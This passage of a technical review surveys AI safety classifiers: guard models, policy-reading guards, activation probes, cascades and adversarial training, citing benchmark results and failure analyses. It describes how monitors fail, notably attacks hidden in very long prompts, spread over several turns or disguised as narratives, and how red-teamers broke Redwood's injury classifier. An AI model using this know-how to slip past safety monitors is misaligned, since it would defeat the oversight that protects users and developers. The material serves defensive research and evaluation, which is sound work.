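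F1 at a fixed threshold can rank a guard that does no better than chance above a more precise one. Llama Guard 3 1B had a higher average F1 than the 8B version (0.485 against 0.423), and Kang and colleagues conclude that small guards can outperform large ones. But the 1B model's recall and precision were both close to 50% in every area, which random guessing would achieve on balanced data. The 8B model missed about half of the harmful messages, though roughly 80% of its flags on messaging were correct.

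Across all guards, average precision on social media was 0.701 and average recall was 0.479. Kang and colleagues describe this as a bias towards avoiding false flags, but on balanced data these averages imply that the guards flagged roughly a fifth of the safe examples. The guards were therefore not very cautious about flagging difficult cases. Their false positive rate should be much lower on ordinary traffic, because the safe examples in this test were deliberately close to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

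Rarer categories improved most between versions of Llama Guard. From the first version to the fourth, average F1 on Instagram's 23 categories rose from 0.294 to 0.605, and F1 on misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. F1 on hate speech peaked at 0.777 in the third version and fell to 0.734 in the fourth. Meta changed both the training data and the base model between versions, so we can't tell from the audit which change helped misinformation or hurt hate speech.

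Severity seemed to matter only in a narrower test, in which Kang and colleagues applied automated attacks to examples that five strong guards had all flagged correctly. In categories based on the EU AI Act, the attacks succeeded less often for practices that the law bans than for less strictly regulated risks. For WildGuard, the success rate on banned practices was close to zero. Clearer definitions or more training on severe harms could explain the difference. The result doesn't show that guards are generally better at catching severe harms, because the test excluded every example that any of the five had missed.

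### The same harm in a new format

A harmful request can arrive as a single prompt, build up over a conversation, or appear only in the log of an AI agent's actions. Longer formats are sometimes easier for guards to classify. Kang and colleagues found that 12 of 14 guards did better on conversations than on single messages when the topic was code, and 13 of 14 did when it was cybersecurity, probably because conversations contain more evidence of intent.

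Agent logs and custom policies are much harder for most guards. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guards on three benchmarks. ATBench contains long agent logs, PolicyGuardBench pairs agent logs with a policy, and DynaBench pairs conversations with a policy. The table gives F1 followed by expected calibration error, both on a 0-to-100 scale.

| Guard model | Built for | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
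|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | prompts and responses | 7.3 / 38.9 | 59.5 / 32.3 | 13.2 / 41.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | prompts and responses | 8.3 / 35.0 | 8.0 / 37.6 | 70.4 / 15.4 |
| AgentDoG 4B | agent logs | 71.1 / 33.6 | 60.6 / 46.3 | 65.9 / 44.7 |
| PolicyGuard 4B | policy violations | 7.1 / 45.0 | 87.6 / 15.2 | 72.0 / 8.2 |
| DynaGuard 4B | custom policies | 60.5 / 22.0 | 59.3 / 45.7 | 75.5 / 19.4 |
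| UniGuard 0.6B | several formats | 66.4 / 7.9 | 64.8 / 10.0 | 74.9 / 5.9 |

Every public guard had a calibration error above 30 points on at least one benchmark, although some were reasonably calibrated on others. If a system sends only low-confidence verdicts to a reviewer, the reviewer never sees the guard's confident mistakes. The specialised guards did best on the kind of test they specialised in, and PolicyGuard's score fell from 87.6 to 7.1 when the agent logs came without a policy.

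UniGuard is Pham and colleagues' attempt to fix this. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite each one as a conversation, as agent logs and as logs of several agents working together. They then trained a small version of Qwen3Guard on all the versions, using two additions to the ordinary loss. One is a contrastive loss, which pulls together the model's internal representations of versions of the same case that have the same label, and pushes other cases away. The other penalises unreliable confidence:

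penalty = 0.2 × max(0, *c* − *r* − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, *r* − *c* − 0.05)²

Here *c* is the model's confidence in its verdict, and *r* is the average probability that it gives the correct label on other versions of the same case. If *c* is 0.95 and *r* is 0.60, the penalty is 0.018. Swapping the two values halves the penalty to 0.009, because overconfidence is the more dangerous error.

Unlike an ordinary audit, this study also varied the ingredients separately. The next table averages the results over the three benchmarks.

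| Training | F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 23.6 | 43.4 |
| Rewritten cases, ordinary loss | 55.7 | 32.8 |
| Rewritten cases and contrastive loss | 69.2 | 30.0 |
| Rewritten cases and confidence penalty | 48.2 | 8.4 |
| All three | 68.7 | 7.9 |

Training on the rewritten cases produced about 32 of the 45 points gained in F1, and the contrastive loss added the rest. Calibration error fell by about 35 points, and the penalty accounted for roughly two-thirds of that. F1 on eight ordinary prompt and response tests fell by only 0.35 points on average.

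Better calibration also made a confidence threshold transfer more reliably to new data. Pham and colleagues chose a threshold that accepted at least 80% of verdicts on their development data and deferred the rest. Without the penalty, it accepted only 34% to 42% of verdicts on the three benchmarks, so a reviewer would have had about three times as many verdicts to check as planned. With the penalty, it accepted 73% to 78%.

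The agent logs in the test resembled UniGuard's training data. About 71% of its training examples were synthetic agent logs, and ATBench differed mainly in how it recorded the agents' actions. The policies were a harder test because UniGuard's main training data contained none. Adding policies from PolicyGuardBench's own training set raised F1 on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3 but barely changed F1 on the other two benchmarks. Pham and colleagues don't claim that their method works for new kinds of harm.

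### Policies that a guard reads at run time

A conventional guard learns its definition of harm in training, so adding a category means collecting examples and retraining. A policy-reading guard instead receives a written policy along with each item it checks. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models of this kind, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, which reason about a developer's policy before giving a verdict. To block a new scam, a developer can add a paragraph describing it to the policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) introduced ready-made policies for products used by teenagers.

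A written rule gives the model new information about a harm that has no training examples, which reweighting and group DRO do not. Whether this is enough depends on how well the model recognizes actual cases from the description.

Some policy-reading guards split the policy into separate questions. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a 3-billion-parameter guard that answers one yes-or-no question at a time about whether an item breaks a rule. Its developers report an F1 of 91.3% on their own test of fine-grained rules. Checking more rules takes more calls, and in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), applying Shieldstral to the policy of the social network Bluesky took ten calls per post, one for each type of harm.

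A guard that reads a policy can also miss anything the policy leaves out. *SingGuard* (2026) states that a guard that ties each verdict to the active rules may label a risk safe if those rules don't cover it. Someone still has to notice a new harm and describe it before the guard can be expected to catch it.

OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.9% for the 20-billion-parameter model on two public moderation datasets, compared with 78.7% and 75.9% for the general model it is based on. OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, especially on complex risks, and that reasoning takes a lot of time and compute. A policy-reading guard is therefore most useful when a harm is too new or too rare to have many examples. A developer could later check its verdicts and use them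 to train a faster classifier.

### Held-out policies for images

To test whether such guards follow the policy, a researcher can change the policy while keeping the content fixed. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 265 images and 28 policies in seven risk categories, such as nudity, violence and privacy. A medical policy might allow a nude image that a family policy blocks. Three vision-language models recorded simple facts about each image, and fixed rules turned those facts into the correct label under each policy.

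The researchers trained two guards of their own in two stages. The first stage taught the models to apply a set of written policies, whose order and names changed at random so that the models couldn't rely on them. The second used pairs in which the same image was allowed under one policy and blocked under another. In addition to the ordinary loss, it used

max(0, *m* − (*s*block − *s*pass))

where *s*block and *s*pass are the scores for "unsafe" under the blocking and the permissive policy. The loss is zero only if the first exceeds the second by at least the margin *m*, so a model that gives an image the same score under both policies always pays a penalty.

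The table shows accuracy (%) on policies from the family used in the first stage of training and on 12 held-out policies. It also shows the percentage of such pairs for which a model got both verdicts right, averaged over groups of pairs with the same image and risk category.

| Model | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, held-out | Pairs, familiar | Pairs, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B (base model) | 50.0 | 51.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
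| PolicyShiftGuard 3B | 86.6 | 61.1 | 79.0 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B (base model) | 54.5 | 50.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| PolicyShiftGuard 7B | 86.3 | 69.9 | 73.8 | 70.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 52.0 | 50.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 51.6 | 51.6 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 68.9 | 42.7 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.1 | 78.3 | 45.4 | 55.9 |
| People | 88.0 | 90.0 | – | – |

Llama Guard 4 and GuardReasoner-VL got at most 11% of the pairs right, while random guessing would get about 25%. They did worse than chance because they usually gave the same verdict under both policies. F1 does not show this failure, because a guard that flagged everything in balanced data would get almost exactly the F1 of 65.9 that the base 3B model got on the familiar policies.

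Training the guards on some policies also improved their accuracy on new ones, but by less. The 7B guard gained 32 points in accuracy over its base model on familiar policies and 19 on held-out ones. The 3B guard gained 37 and 9. The 7B guard's F1 fell from 86.8 on familiar policies to 67.0 on held-out ones, and the 3B guard's fell from 85.6 to 47.8. People, GPT-5.4 and Gemini all did slightly better on the held-out policies, so those policies weren't simply harder. Gemini, which had no training on this task, was also more accurate than either guard on the held-out policies, though much slower.

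Paired training accounted for some of the improvement on held-out policies. In the 7B guard, the second stage raised F1 on these policies from 57.9 to 67.0, while F1 on familiar policies fell by one point. When Song and colleagues removed the pair loss but kept the additional training, average F1 across both sets was 59.2, down from 72.9 before the second stage, so the pair loss mattered, not just the extra examples. But in the 3B guard, the second stage raised F1 on held-out policies by only 1.4 points.

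The new policies set different boundaries within the same seven risk categories. A model that has learned to recognise weapons can apply a new rule about weapons more easily than a rule about something it has never learned to recognise. Models did better on nudity and violence than on privacy, brand safety or restricted goods, which depend on finer details. The experiment therefore supports using written rules to redefine a known harm, but it is weaker evidence that they can define an entirely new one.

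### Predicting a guard's mistakes

No audit can cover everything a guard will encounter in use, and privacy rules may prevent people from reading the real traffic. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested whether a second model can predict which of a guard's verdicts are wrong. They collected three guards' verdicts on 13 safety and security datasets, then repeatedly built the predictor using 12 of the datasets and tested it on the one left out.

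The best predictors were versions of GPT-5.4 given instructions and ten labelled examples. The table compares each guard's accuracy with the accuracy of its best predictor, averaged over the held-out datasets.

| Guard model | Guard's accuracy | Guard's false negative rate | Best predictor's accuracy | Datasets with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 59% | 84% | 11 of 13 |
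| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 46% | 79% | 6 of 13 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 69% | 49% | 83% | 9 of 13 |

The gain over always trusting the guard was largest for the weakest guard, at about 26 points. For Qwen3Guard, there was a gain on fewer than half of the datasets. The guards' high miss rates may be partly due to the choice of data, because many of the datasets contain prompt injections rather than requests for harmful content.

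When there are only two labels, predicting that a verdict is wrong is the same as giving the opposite verdict. The predictor is therefore a second harm classifier that also sees the guard's verdict. GPT-5.4 is probably much more capable than these guards, so the gains may come mostly from its being better at recognising harm, not from having learned how each guard tends to fail. Having GPT-5.4 classify the same items without seeing the guard's verdict would separate the two explanations.

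Smaller predictors also gave probabilities, which were useful for ranking but not as estimates of accuracy. Even the best-calibrated predictor had a calibration error of about 21 points, so an operator who averaged these probabilities to estimate a guard's error rate on private traffic could be far off. By ranking the verdicts, an operator could keep 38% to 52% of them, depending on the guard, while limiting errors among those kept to 15%. For very private traffic, Faulkner and colleagues tried replacing the text with a noisy numerical fingerprint. With that version and an error limit of 10%, an operator could keep only 14% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts and under 2% of the other two guards'.

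Leaving out one dataset is also an easier test than leaving out a kind of harm. Four of the 13 datasets contain indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads, so the predictor always had examples of this attack from other datasets. Leaving out all four at once would better test how it handles an attack it has no examples of.

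## Tests of activation probes under planned distribution shifts

Activation probes are so small that their developers can train hundreds of versions and change one part at a time, unlike auditors of a finished guard model. They can also choose the distribution shifts in advance. In the studies so far, a better way of combining the evidence in a text solved the problem of very long inputs but did little to help probes catch harmful requests rewritten as narratives.

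### From activations to a score

A probe turns an LLM's activations into a decision in four steps:

1. For every token, or word fragment, each layer of the LLM computes an activation, which is a list of thousands of numbers.
2. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results, which gives each token a score.
3. It combines the token scores into one score for the whole text.
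4. It compares this score with a threshold.

Steps 2 to 4 take very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

There are three common ways to combine the token scores. The mean gives every token equal weight. The maximum keeps only the highest score. An attention probe learns a second number *aⱼ* for each token, which determines how much that token's score *sⱼ* counts:

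Σ exp(*aⱼ*) *sⱼ* / Σ exp(*aⱼ*)

Suppose a harmful passage has 50 tokens that each score 4, and every other token scores −2. The attention probe gives each harmful token 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one.

| Combined by | Text of 100 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Attention | 4.0 | 0.0 | −1.7 |
| Maximum | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

A completely harmless text scores −2 with all three methods. At 100,000 tokens, the mean for the harmful text is −1.997, so almost any threshold that caught it would also flag harmless texts. With attention, the problem appears only in longer texts, but at 900,000 tokens the ordinary tokens outweigh the harmful passage by 18 to 1.

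The maximum token score doesn't fall as a text gets longer, but every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and these errors are independent, the false positive rate is 0.01% for texts of 100 tokens, about 10% for 100,000 and 59% for 900,000.

### The Gemini data and error weights

Kramár and colleagues compared these and other designs on requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probes score prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, not its outputs. Cyber misuse is a hard test because an attacker and a defender may ask nearly the same question about a vulnerability.

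The test used nine types of data, only some of which were in the training or validation data.

| Type of data in the test | In training | In validation | Error weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | yes | yes | 50 |
| Ordinary long prompts | no | no | 50 |
| Hard benign short prompts | yes | no | 2 |
| Hard benign conversations | yes | no | 2 |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | 5 |
| Attacks over several turns | yes | no | 5 |
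| Long attacks | no | no | 5 |
| Published jailbreaks | no | no | 5 |
| Automated red-team prompts | no | no | 5 |

The hard benign prompts resemble attacks but make legitimate requests, such as to explain how a past breach happened. The long prompts combine a short request with several code repositories, and the ordinary long prompts average over 900,000 tokens. For the published jailbreaks, the researchers modified the short attacks with known tricks, such as adding a special suffix. For the red-team prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a narrative, and another model checked that the response was still harmful.

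No prompt appears in more than one split, and even the familiar types of prompt differ between splits. For example, the ordinary short prompts are unrelated to coding in the validation data but are all coding requests in the test data. The training set had only 3,175 examples, including just 41 multi-turn attacks.

The weights turn the nine error rates into one weighted average. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counts as much as 10 extra points of misses, or 25 extra points of false alarms on hard benign prompts. Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold to minimise this average on the validation data. Since those contain only ordinary short prompts and short attacks, the threshold minimises

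(50 × false positive rate + 5 × false negative rate) / 55

The weight of 2 on hard benign prompts therefore affects the final test score but not the threshold.

### Long inputs and disguised requests

Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. The table gives error rates (%) for five probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the same prompts according to written instructions.

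| Error | Mean linear | Attention | Attention, trained on long prompts | Selected probe | AlphaEvolve probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Hard benign short prompts flagged | 11.4 | 10.1 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Hard benign conversations flagged | 8.2 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 11.5 | 6.6 | 19.7 |
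| Short attacks missed | 13.7 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 9.7 | 8.6 |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1 | 87.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3 | 35.9 | 29.3 | 26.3 | 32.1 | 13.5 |
| Published jailbreaks missed | 70.5 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 11.3 | 8.7 |
| Automated red-team prompts missed | 47.6 | 43.4 | 35.5 | 42.5 | 27.6 | 20.7 |

The selected probe takes an attention-weighted average of token scores over every window of 10 consecutive tokens, then keeps the highest average. A harmful passage can fill a window however long the rest of the prompt is. A single harmless token with a high score affects the result less than it would if the probe took the maximum over individual tokens, because its neighbours usually lower the average. With equal weights, for example, one token scoring 4 and nine scoring −2 average −1.4.

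This design almost eliminated the failure on long attacks. The published rates are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, of which the mean probe missed 229, the plain attention probe 203 and the selected probe 7. Despite the small sample, the selected probe's true miss rate is probably between 1.5% and 6%. In Kramár and colleagues' results, plain attention flagged none of the ordinary long prompts and missed most of the long attacks, as expected from dilution, although they write that it raises too many false alarms on long inputs.

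Two other comparisons show the effect of aggregation more directly. In one, the researchers trained a mean linear probe, then replaced the mean with the highest value of a moving average when they used it. The miss rate on long attacks fell from 99% to 2%. However, false alarms rose from 0.5% to 13.6% on ordinary long prompts and from 8% to 75% on hard benign conversations. In the other, they replaced the weighted average in a trained attention probe with a maximum. The probe then caught every long attack but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. Training with the maximum cut these false alarms to 8% in one version, but they reached 82% in a version with more attention heads (separate sets of attention weights).

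Adding long prompts to the training data also solved the problem, and the plain attention probe then missed only 1.3% of long attacks. But the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory, and training cost 22 times as much. The new design worked nearly as well without this expense.

Changing the design helped much less with the red-team prompts. The selected probe missed 42% of them, compared with 43% for plain attention and 48% for the mean. Training on long prompts didn't solve this problem either. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many, perhaps because a full language model can better identify the real request in a narrative. Some probes caught far more but raised many false alarms. The attention probe that used a maximum missed only 4% of the red-team prompts but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts.

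Miss rates also depend heavily on the chosen weights. In an earlier analysis, Kramár and colleagues gave misses a weight of 1. The selected probe flagged only 0.2% of ordinary short prompts but missed 70% of the red-team prompts and 39% of the multi-turn attacks.

The gains on published jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks are harder to attribute to aggregation, because the attention probes also pass each activation through a small neural network and the mean linear probe was a weak baseline. The mean linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81 on a collection of public datasets, compared with 0.94 for logistic regression (another linear classifier) in earlier work. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings they had tuned for larger probes.

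The paper's overall scores match the nine error rates only if misses have a weight of 2, but the stated weight is 5. With a weight of 5, the selected probe's error is about 4.2% instead of 2.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's is 3.1% instead of 2.0%. The mean probe is still much worse, at 12.3%.

A developer also can't expect a repair to work this well for a shift that nobody anticipated. Kramár and colleagues designed the new probes after finding that older ones failed on long inputs, and they chose the selected probe after comparing test results. The AlphaEvolve probe was developed with even more feedback. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, and the scores it used counted errors on long prompts.

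Performance on the validation data did not reliably predict performance under the other shifts. Among the 100 versions of a design, the version that did best on the test data was often much better than the version with the lowest validation error. As with the standard subgroup benchmarks, choosing a model well requires some examples of the cases where it might fail.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

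If 0.01% of prompts were harmful and all of those were short attacks, only about 1.3% of the selected probe's flags would be correct. A probe with this error rate is better suited to deciding which prompts need further checking. A cascade does this with two thresholds. It accepts the probe's classification if the score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and sends prompts with scores in between to a language model.

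Running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a Gemini classifier. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. They give the share of prompts sent to Flash at the best setting as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The saving is well established, but the gain in accuracy is not, because the error bars are wide and the researchers explored the thresholds on the test data.

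A cascade of a probe and a language model can be more accurate than the language model alone if the two make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, the rank correlation between their probe's scores and a separate guard model's was lower than that between two guard models' scores. When their production system escalates an exchange, it therefore combines both scores, adding 0.55 times the probe's logit to 0.45 times the guard model's. The full system uses about a fortieth of the compute needed to run their earlier exchange classifier on everything. Using a probe instead of a small language model for the first stage accounts for roughly a factor of eight, and the rest comes from having two stages, newer models and more efficient software.

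Like abstention, a cascade has the weakness that an attack the probe confidently scores as harmless never reaches the language model. The cascade's lower threshold therefore has to be low enough to escalate unfamiliar attacks, which also increases the compute it uses.

### Weighting the most suspicious tokens

The Anthropic probe must score an answer while the LLM is still generating it, but each training label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. If every token counts equally in the training loss, training pushes the probe's predicted probability of harm for the shared paragraph towards 50%.

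Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to address this. They first averaged the token logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that a single odd token would matter less. They then weighted the loss at each position *t* according to its smoothed logit *zₜ*:

*wₜ* = exp(*zₜ*/τ) / Σ exp(*zₛ*/τ)

The sum runs over all positions *s* in the exchange. τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. For three positions with logits of −4, 0 and 4, the weights are 0.0003, 0.018 and 0.982.

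| Label of the exchange | Loss at logits −4, 0 and 4 | Average with equal weights | Average with these weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4.02, 0.69, 0.02 | 1.58 | 0.03 |
| Benign | 0.02, 0.69, 4.02 | 1.58 | 3.96 |

In a harmful exchange, one clearly suspicious passage is enough for a low loss, so the probe can give the harmless beginning a low score without penalty. In a benign exchange, the same passage raises the loss to two and a half times what it would be with equal weights. This heavier penalty fits how the system works, because a single false flag stops an answer.

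This method reweights tokens within each example. A class weight ideally only moves the threshold, whereas these weights change which tokens the probe learns from. On benign exchanges, the method resembles group DRO because the tokens with the highest loss get the most weight. On harmful exchanges, it does the opposite, giving the most weight to tokens the probe already scores as harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues trained probes with both changes, only one, or neither, and tested them on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. Each change alone reduced the number of attacks that got through, and the two together reduced it the most. Every version refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations, so a lower threshold can't explain the improvement.

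The final probe used activations from all of the LLM's layers and let through about 1.4% of the attacks, while probes on fewer layers did worse. A window of around 16 tokens worked best, and much longer windows made the probe less accurate. The probe nearly matched a guard model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 but flagged more benign scientific requests. Calibration on ordinary conversations can hide these false positives.

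The ablation covered new attempts by new people, but all the attempts sought information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The exchanges were also fixed, so no attacker could respond to the changes. The researchers cut off the exchanges at 20,000 tokens, so the result doesn't show how the probe would handle the million-token prompts in the Gemini study.

### When the whole text matters

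A maximum is a poor choice if the classification depends on the whole text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations that could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on examples written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes, mental health posts and conversations with AI assistants.

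They compared six ways of combining token scores. Attention, the mean and an average weighted by the scores themselves worked best, while the maximum, the highest windowed average and the last token alone generally did worse. The mean failed in the Gemini study because a short attack was hidden in a huge prompt, whereas here the evidence was often spread throughout a much shorter text.

The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on the unfamiliar datasets, about as good as medium-sized language models. But at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. The test was somewhat easier than real use because GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data and the researchers removed ambiguous cases.

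Handwritten examples showed that the probe still relied partly on individual words. It flagged a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same question without "emergency". It also gave a request for ways to harass people a lower score when a request for a Barcelona itinerary came before it.

McKenzie and colleagues also built cascades, in which the probe sent the cases nearest its median score to a language model. This works on their test sets, where half the cases are high-stakes and the median lies near the boundary between the two classes. If only one case in 10,000 were harmful, the median would lie among benign cases, and the probe would send those to the language model. A developer would need to place the thresholds near the decision boundary instead.

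### New data, new models and what remained

A few labelled examples from the setting where a probe will be used can improve it a lot. When McKenzie and colleagues added 32 labelled examples from the target datasets to the synthetic training data, the probes improved noticeably. With more examples, the probes outperformed the best language model that had received only instructions. The synthetic data still helped when 256 real examples were available.

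Extra training data from one source may not improve a probe's performance on another. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained spam detectors on 1 to 10 spam emails. For the five best probes, using 1,750 ordinary emails instead of only as many as there were spam emails raised AUROC on email by an average of 0.045 and recall at a 1% false positive rate by 9 percentage points. On text messages, which were not in the training data, AUROC rose by only 0.012 and recall fell by 3 percentage points.

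Developers can also change the input that produces the activations. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed each user message with an instruction to classify the request, then applied the probe to the resulting activations. They trained the probe on some safety datasets and tested it on one left out. The instruction raised AUROC by up to about 4 points on average, and the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked as well as "malicious" and "benign". The gains were largest where the original probe was weakest. But unfamiliar datasets remained difficult. David and Fomin cite an earlier study in which AUROC was 8 to 16 points lower on datasets left out of training than on familiar ones.

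Updating an LLM changes its activations even when the traffic stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes and their thresholds fixed through 16 updates to public models. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in every such comparison. The probes still ranked prompts about as well as before, but the old thresholds no longer gave the target false positive rate. Resetting the threshold on stored benign prompts restored that rate in all nine cases in their first set of tests, without new labels or retraining.

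Very long inputs are the clearest case of a shift that a better architecture fixed. Labelled examples from the new setting improved detection in unfamiliar kinds of conversation, and after a model update, probes mostly needed a new threshold. Attacks over several turns and requests disguised as narratives remained difficult to detect. The selected Gemini probe missed 26% of the multi-turn attacks and 42% of the disguised requests, even though all of them concerned cyberattacks, the one kind of harm it had been trained to detect.

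## Red-teaming by attackers who adapt

Most of the tests described so far used a fixed set of prompts, written or collected in advance. Adaptive attackers, who change their inputs in response to what the classifier blocks, have broken classifiers that did very well on fixed tests. Training on the failures these attackers find makes a classifier harder to break, but there is little evidence that it helps much against attacks unlike those in the training data.

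### Why fixed tests overstate robustness

A fixed test measures an average. Let miss(*x*) be 1 if attack *x* gets past the classifier and 0 if it doesn't. The test reports

average of miss(*x*) over the attacks in the test set

An attacker needs only one attack that works, so the quantity that matters to them is

maximum of miss(*x*) over all the attacks they could find

The average can be tiny while the maximum is 1. Group DRO also minimises a maximum, but only over subgroups the developer defined in advance.

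If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past a classifier, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and a 99% chance within 500. An attacker who learns from each refusal should need fewer attempts, and can then reuse the method that worked. Researchers who study adaptive attackers therefore often measure how many hours or queries a success takes.

Fixed tests also become easier with time, because developers can train on published attacks. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports that in image recognition, researchers have often defeated new defences by tuning existing attacks to them.

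### Redwood's injury classifier

Adversarial training means finding inputs that a classifier gets wrong, labelling them, and adding them to the training data. Unlike reweighting, it supplies new examples where the classifier fails.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The task was deliberately simple. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and a classifier had to block any sentence that introduced an injury. The classifier was a version of DeBERTa with 304 million parameters. Its original training data contained 166,210 story excerpts, about 10% of them injurious, and Ziegler and colleagues repeated the injurious ones up to five times.

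They then attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each:

1. Contractors wrote injurious examples that the classifier scored as safe. This added 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those examples, which added 12,514.
3. Contractors edited existing examples with a tool that suggested changes, which added 4,904.

Human labellers checked the new examples, and many turned out to be harmless. After each round, the researchers removed an equal number of the original excerpts, so a larger training set can't explain the improvement.

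The next table gives the average time that contractors needed to find a new failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Contractors worked | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| with the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the work of breaking the classifier, but an attacker could still do it in under an hour. The benefit carried over somewhat between types of attack. Contractors using the tool took longer to break classifiers trained only on handwritten and paraphrased examples than to break the original. Later classifiers caught most of the attacks aimed at earlier ones. Most of the attacks aimed at later classifiers got past the earlier ones, which suggests that the remaining failures were mostly old ones nobody had found yet, with few created by retraining.

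Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary story excerpts. The four versions of the classifier each missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious excerpts in a random test set of 100,033. With so few misses, adversarial training could easily have halved or doubled the true miss rate without the test showing it. If a classifier misses two examples, a 95% interval for the expected number of misses runs from 0.2 to 7.2.

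Deliberate search found a failure in the original classifier far more cheaply than random testing would have. Redwood Research's first post about the project estimated that only 0.003% of the sentences the classifier let through would contain an injury. Finding one failure by random sampling would have required labelling about 30,000 sentences and cost around $10,000, whereas a contractor with the tool found one in 13 minutes for about $8.

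That low failure rate also depended on a very strict threshold. The classifier blocked any sentence it gave more than about a 0.2% probability of containing an injury, which included around a quarter of the harmless sentences. A story generator can write another sentence, and readers barely noticed a loss of quality, but a chatbot that blocked a quarter of its harmless answers would be almost useless.

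### Redwood's reassessment

A few months later, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) called the tone of the first post too positive. The project had aimed for a system that never produced an injurious output as far as anyone could tell, but the classifier was not adversarially robust. One researcher took about 40 minutes to construct an example with an obvious, fatal injury, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of being injurious.

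The classifier had also learned less from the attacks than the doubled times suggest. At a threshold of 0.5, it labelled more than 99% of the held-out examples from the third round as harmless, though about two-thirds described injuries. The improvement was visible only at the strict threshold. Redwood's explanation is that the small model couldn't learn much from roughly 6,000 adversarial examples.

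Redwood suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of attacks by Redwood's contractors, without becoming more robust to other attacks. The experiment can't rule this out, because the same people and tools produced the training data and tested the final classifier.

Two choices probably made this problem worse. The researchers updated the model only once while collecting the third round of attacks, so contractors could keep using the same simple tactics. With many small rounds, the classifier would have learned to block each tactic, forcing the contractors to find others. The contractors also tried to get the lowest possible score while keeping the example injurious, which led them to submit borderline cases. As a result, the training data had few obvious injuries of the kind the classifier later missed. Because of these choices, Redwood doesn't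 consider the project strong evidence that adversarial training can't work.

### Training data from written rules

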